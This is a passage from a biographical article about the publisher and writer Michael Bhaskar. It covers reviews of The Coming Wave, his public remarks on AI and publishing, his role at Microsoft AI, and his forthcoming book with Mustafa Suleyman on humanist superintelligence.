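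*The Coming Wave* came with an unusual amount of praise from famous people, including Bill Gates and Yuval Noah Harari. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called it the best analysis yet of what AI means for humanity, but he had also co-founded Inflection with Suleyman. In *AI Techno Determinism and Techno Pessimism*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, a self-described jaded critic thought the book didn't need the hype. He found it thoughtful and "quite compelling", with some flaws.

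The most searching review is *AI’s Wave* (2024), by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs in Issues in Science and Technology. They were persuaded by the three-quarters of the book that explain why containment looks impossible, but found many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They mainly criticized the call for an "Apollo program" on AI safety and biosafety. They cited the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not get people out of poverty. Mitcham and Fuchs think international AI safety is more like poverty than the moon landing, which was difficult but had a goal everyone could agree on.

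The book has a partial answer, since technical safety is only the first of its ten steps and the rest deal with politics and culture. But the reviewers also doubted that the United States, the European Union or any existing body could lead the world on this. Suleyman and Bhaskar nearly agree. They admit that when people say "we" must control technology, no such "we" exists, and they answer "let's build one" without explaining how. Mitcham and Fuchs wondered whether Suleyman was suffering from pessimism aversion himself. The question is fair, because he and Bhaskar end the first chapter by insisting that containment must be possible, when it may be necessary without being possible.

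In *The Coming Wave*, a review for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) thought Suleyman "spot on" about the containment problem but wrong to rely on the nation-state. If almost anyone can use the technology, no country can contain it alone, and competition between countries is part of what drives it. They wanted states to give up some sovereignty to cooperate. The book's seventh step already calls for treaties and new global institutions, so the disagreement is smaller than they suggest, though a treaty depends on the same governments that the book expects the wave to weaken.

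Other readers doubted the danger. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing the book for Air University Press, called it "overly alarmist", though he also considered it solid and well researched. Suleyman and Bhaskar anticipate this objection. They say that people who find the book overblown have fallen into pessimism aversion, but they could say that of any sceptic, right or wrong. Their stronger reply is that even a small chance of an engineered pandemic deserves urgent attention because so many people could die. That argument works only if the chance isn't negligible, and the seminar story is not enough to show this.

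Worley also thought the book lacked detail on synthetic biology, and attributed this to Suleyman's background in AI. The page counts in the table of contents support his view, with 28 pages for the chapter on AI and 13 for the one on biology. Khooshabeh and Underwood, by contrast, credited Suleyman with contributing directly to both fields through DeepMind. DeepMind's work on protein structures was biology, but predicting the shape of a protein is different from engineering an organism.

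A review titled *The Coming Wave*, on the forum site GreaterWrong, criticizes Suleyman for being mostly vague about what failure would look like. The book describes particular disasters, such as pandemics and automated wars, but its general definition of failure includes any technology that does more harm than good. Regulators would find it hard to know when a technology had reached that point.

The reader who posted the extracts on LibraryThing gave the book five stars but raised perhaps the simplest objection, that containment depends on "gut-level buy-in" from the people who build the technology, which an apocalyptic cult won't give. Choke points and Esvelt's plan are the book's best reply, because they don't require the attacker's cooperation. They can make an attack harder and less deadly, but they can't rule one out.

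Few of these reviewers paid Bhaskar much attention. Khooshabeh and Underwood name him only in the heading. Mitcham and Fuchs mention his "assistance" but call him a technology journalist, although he had spent his career in publishing. The academic *Book review* in MacEwan University's online repository is unusual in attributing the argument to "Suleyman and Bhaskar". The Bookseller, Britain's book trade magazine, also treated him as a co-author in *Bhaskar steps down as Canelo publishing director to focus on writing*. Publishers Weekly's *The Coming Wave* called the book a "shrewd debut", which was true of Suleyman but not of Bhaskar, who had already written three books.

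## His own statements on AI and his work at Microsoft AI

Bhaskar was giving talks on AI more than four years before *The Coming Wave* came out. His own list of appearances, *Michael Bhaskar Talks etc*, includes "Will machines take all the writing jobs?" at Google Academy London in February 2019, the last year of his DeepMind consultancy. That May he spoke in Thessaloniki on curation, AI and the future of publishing. The list gives only the titles, so a long 2021 interview with the novelist Joanna Penn for her podcast, The Creative Penn, is a much better record of what he thought before ChatGPT.

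### Warnings to the book trade

Much of Penn's October 2021 conversation with Bhaskar was about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT. He had tried it and was stunned. He called it "a true existential-level event for publishers" and complained that they hadn't even played with it. He urged people to imagine "GPT-15" in ten years' time. He said publishers had been just as short-sighted about Amazon, which they once took for another bookselling account that would never matter as much as Waterstones or the supermarkets.

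He had been thinking about language models since his time at DeepMind, and he told Penn more about that job than appears in his biographies. He called it "a kind of consultancy gig" and said he spent the two years learning what was coming in AI and thinking through the issues, particularly the social and ethical ones. His work there was probably about AI's effects on society, though he named nothing he had written.

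Bhaskar's main proposal was that the whole publishing trade agree to disclose which text a machine had generated. Penn was already adding a note to the back of her next novel saying she had used an AI writing tool. He thought books were a good place to start because an author and a publisher control everything that goes into them, which is not true of social media. News organisations and governments might then copy the standard. But he wondered whether anyone was willing to spend three years explaining it to publishers who weren't interested.

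The main difficulty with labelling is deciding what counts as AI use. Penn said she used the tool mostly as an extended thesaurus, and readers would learn very little from a label that covered both this and a machine-written chapter. The label would also be difficult to check because, as Penn pointed out, newly generated text passes plagiarism software. Bhaskar suggested that authors might one day record their use of AI on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, although this would prove only what they had declared, not that it was true.

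Bhaskar considered AI narration of audiobooks inevitable and thought it "futile" to resist, because the cost of narrators keeps so many books from being recorded. He thought human narrators would survive because listeners are attached to particular voices. He expected contracts to change last. Penn wanted authors to be able to sell human and AI narration rights separately, but Bhaskar predicted that any publisher would "furiously resist" this.

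He also told her that writers' earnings rise more or less in line with their output. Someone who writes a book every two or three years will struggle to make a living, but the income from two or three books a year for a decade can add up. He didn't connect this with AI, but if a writing tool lets every author produce three books a year, that pace is no longer an advantage, and readers have even more to choose from. If the argument of *Curation* is right, the money should then go to whoever helps readers choose.

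On a podcast for authors, Bhaskar said he was "massively excited" about AI overall. He pointed out that the best Go players had adopted a freer and more creative style after DeepMind's program beat human players. But he said that people's fears could not be dismissed. The dangers he named were misinformation, in pictures and video as well as text, and "the risk of losing something". These are much milder than the engineered pandemics in the book he published with Suleyman two years later, but that subject would have been out of place on the podcast.

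By autumn 2023 the publishing trade shared Bhaskar's interest in AI. The Independent Publishers Guild devoted its autumn conference to AI, and more than 400 people came, according to The Bookseller. Bhaskar spoke there on 20 September and gave five more talks on AI in the next nine weeks.

IBPA, the American association of independent publishers, reports that Bhaskar told an online panel for *Publishers Weekly* that AI would affect publishing more profoundly than ebooks had, because even the core of the work could now be automated. Pace University's publishing blog reports that he called this an "earthquake moment" and said he had met more fear and loathing of AI in the trade than acceptance. He wanted managers to encourage experiments and set firm guidelines.

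He described the copyright problem at the same event without offering a solution. He said that there was no established way to make money from AI-generated content, and that any single book contributes a minuscule amount to a large AI model. If a developer paid £50 million to train a model on a million books, each book would earn only £50, which its author and publisher would have to split. Collective licensing exists for such cases, where a developer may owe very little for each book but a great deal in total. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which collects photocopying fees for British authors and publishers, had discussed AI at the guild's conference the week before.

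In November he was more reassuring. At a London panel, which Mir (2023) reports in *How Can AI Help Publishers and Authors?*, he said that AI does tasks well but not roles. Most people in publishing have roles, which change rapidly and call for initiative, so he said AI could never take over the industry in the way people fear. He also doubted that any AI would write a book as well as a human. But he added that people had to be ready for "capable agents" that could do hugely complex jobs.

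These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because an agent is a system that acts with some initiative. The forecast about agents has held up better. In Nadella and Suleyman's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, a pair of memos from March 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that AI products were moving from answering questions to carrying out multi-step tasks.

### The job at Microsoft

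Bhaskar joined Microsoft AI between March and November 2024. Nadella announced its creation on 19 March in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024), and by November The Writing Platform's *MIX 2025 Call for Presentations* (2024) described Bhaskar as "currently working for Microsoft AI". He had left Canelo's management that January, so he was a full-time writer for at most ten months before joining.

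According to the speakers' bureau page *Michael Bhaskar keynote speaker*, the most detailed source on the post, Bhaskar works on strategy and communications and leads a research team called MAI Futures, devoted to "scenario planning, horizon scanning and thought leadership". Scenario planning means working out several plausible futures and what to do in each. Bhaskar had tried something similar in a 2019 London talk, "Eight Scenarios for the Future of Publishing". Horizon scanning means looking for early signs of change, and thought leadership is a marketing term for publishing ideas to build a reputation. The team therefore seems to do both research and publicity, but the page doesn't name anything it has produced.

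In March 2026 Microsoft reorganised the division. Jacob Andreou took charge of Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and Suleyman concentrated on building models. The memos name only senior executives, so Bhaskar's absence from them means little. His scenario planning seems closer to Suleyman's work than to Copilot, so he has probably stayed. But the biographies that mention his job are either undated or, like the MIX Conference's *Michael Bhaskar*, written for an event in July 2025, so they don't show whether he did.

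### A second book with Suleyman

Bhaskar and Suleyman have sold another book, provisionally titled *Humanist Superintelligence*. The Bookseller reported that Paul Whitlatch of the American imprint Crown Currency negotiated world rights directly with them, and that Stuart Williams acquired the British rights for The Bodley Head. The report is undated and gives no publication date for the book. The title suggests that they made the deal after November 2025, when Suleyman set out the idea in an essay.

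According to the publisher, the book continues from *The Coming Wave* and deals with the "imminent arrival" of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance. It will also cover "seemingly conscious" machines, Suleyman's term for AI that appears conscious, whether or not it is. The Bookseller calls Bhaskar Suleyman's "writing partner", while the publisher's description says "Suleyman and Bhaskar lay out a bold humanist framework". That is more credit than Bhaskar received on the British jacket of *The Coming Wave*.

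In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Microsoft would build systems for particular fields and limit their autonomy, rather than build one that beats humans at everything. His best example is a medical system that solved 85% of the very difficult diagnostic cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He says human doctors solve about 20% at most. Such a system can be far better than any doctor at diagnosis without being able to do much else. It should therefore be easier to control, which makes this approach a sensible response to the containment problem in *The Coming Wave*.

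However, another of Suleyman's examples is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, work and cope with daily life. It is hard to see how a system that does all this could be narrow. He also admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to overcome this.

The essay also had a commercial purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that an agreement with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from doing its own research on AGI (AI that matches people at all tasks) and had capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman published the essay on the day he announced a new superintelligence team, and ended it by inviting people to apply for jobs. In his March 2026 memo, he promised models that would "help improve all our products" and reduce costs. In his own memo, Nadella mentioned keeping humans in control,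 but models for every Microsoft product sound much more general than the medical system.

A month after the essay, the magazine Noema published O'Sullivan's (2025) *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a broader attack on the industry that accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. The accusation is only partly true of Suleyman, who welcomes outside oversight, says people should reject technology that doesn't improve their lives, and even mentions routes "away from superintelligence". But he also asks who should judge whether the technology will do more good than harm, doesn't answer, and finishes by promising that Microsoft will build it.

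### Writing about AI from inside Microsoft

Suleyman signed the essay alone, and it doesn't mention Bhaskar. Microsoft AI also funds a magazine, *The Humanist Review of AI*, published by Suleyman and edited by Anabelle Nicoud, according to magCulture's *The Humanist Review of AI #1*. The second issue includes a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). A team devoted to thought leadership could well have helped with the essay or the magazine, but Bhaskar has no public credit for either.

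The magazine prints some disagreement. In the first issue, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that a world without work would be as attractive as AI optimists suppose. magCulture found the issue more nuanced than a sceptic might expect, though it also sells the magazine, for £23. But it is easier for a company to publish an outside critic than for one of its employees to criticise it.

Bhaskar's co-author, Suleyman, heads the division that employs him, so any disagreement between them about the book is also a disagreement with his boss. Several proposals in *The Coming Wave*, including licences and compulsory audits, would now apply to his employer. His situation has changed even more with regard to copyright. In 2023 he spoke as a publisher with books to protect, and he has since joined a company that builds language models. The MIX call for presentations noted that many writers accuse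 such companies of vast copyright infringement. It also advertised him as a speaker, but a later notice, The Writing Platform's *MIX 2025*, names another keynote speaker, and it is unclear whether his session took place.

As a Microsoft employee, Bhaskar could leave out an awkward subject without being ordered to, and readers would have no way of knowing. In a job advert, Microsoft describes its communications staff as "telling the stories that help people fall in love with Microsoft". He may have nothing to do with that team, but communications is part of his job too. The Bookseller's announcement of the second book calls him "a writer and publisher" and doesn't mention that he has worked for Microsoft, which the book itself should do.

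In his defence, Bhaskar held most of his known views before he took the job. He was already excited about AI in 2021 and co-wrote *The Coming Wave* while still running a publishing company. His optimism can't have come from working at Microsoft, though Microsoft may have hired him partly because of it. Working inside an AI company has also taught him things that outsiders learn late, as his early warnings about GPT-3 show. Microsoft evidently allows some candour, since Suleyman wrote on its website that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how superintelligence could be kept under control. That admission is awkward for a company trying to build superintelligence, although it also helps to sell Microsoft's supposedly safer version.

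Readers will have less reason to worry about who employs Bhaskar if the second book argues for rules that could delay or stop one of Microsoft's own models, and more reason if it mainly argues for trusting developers with humanist intentions.
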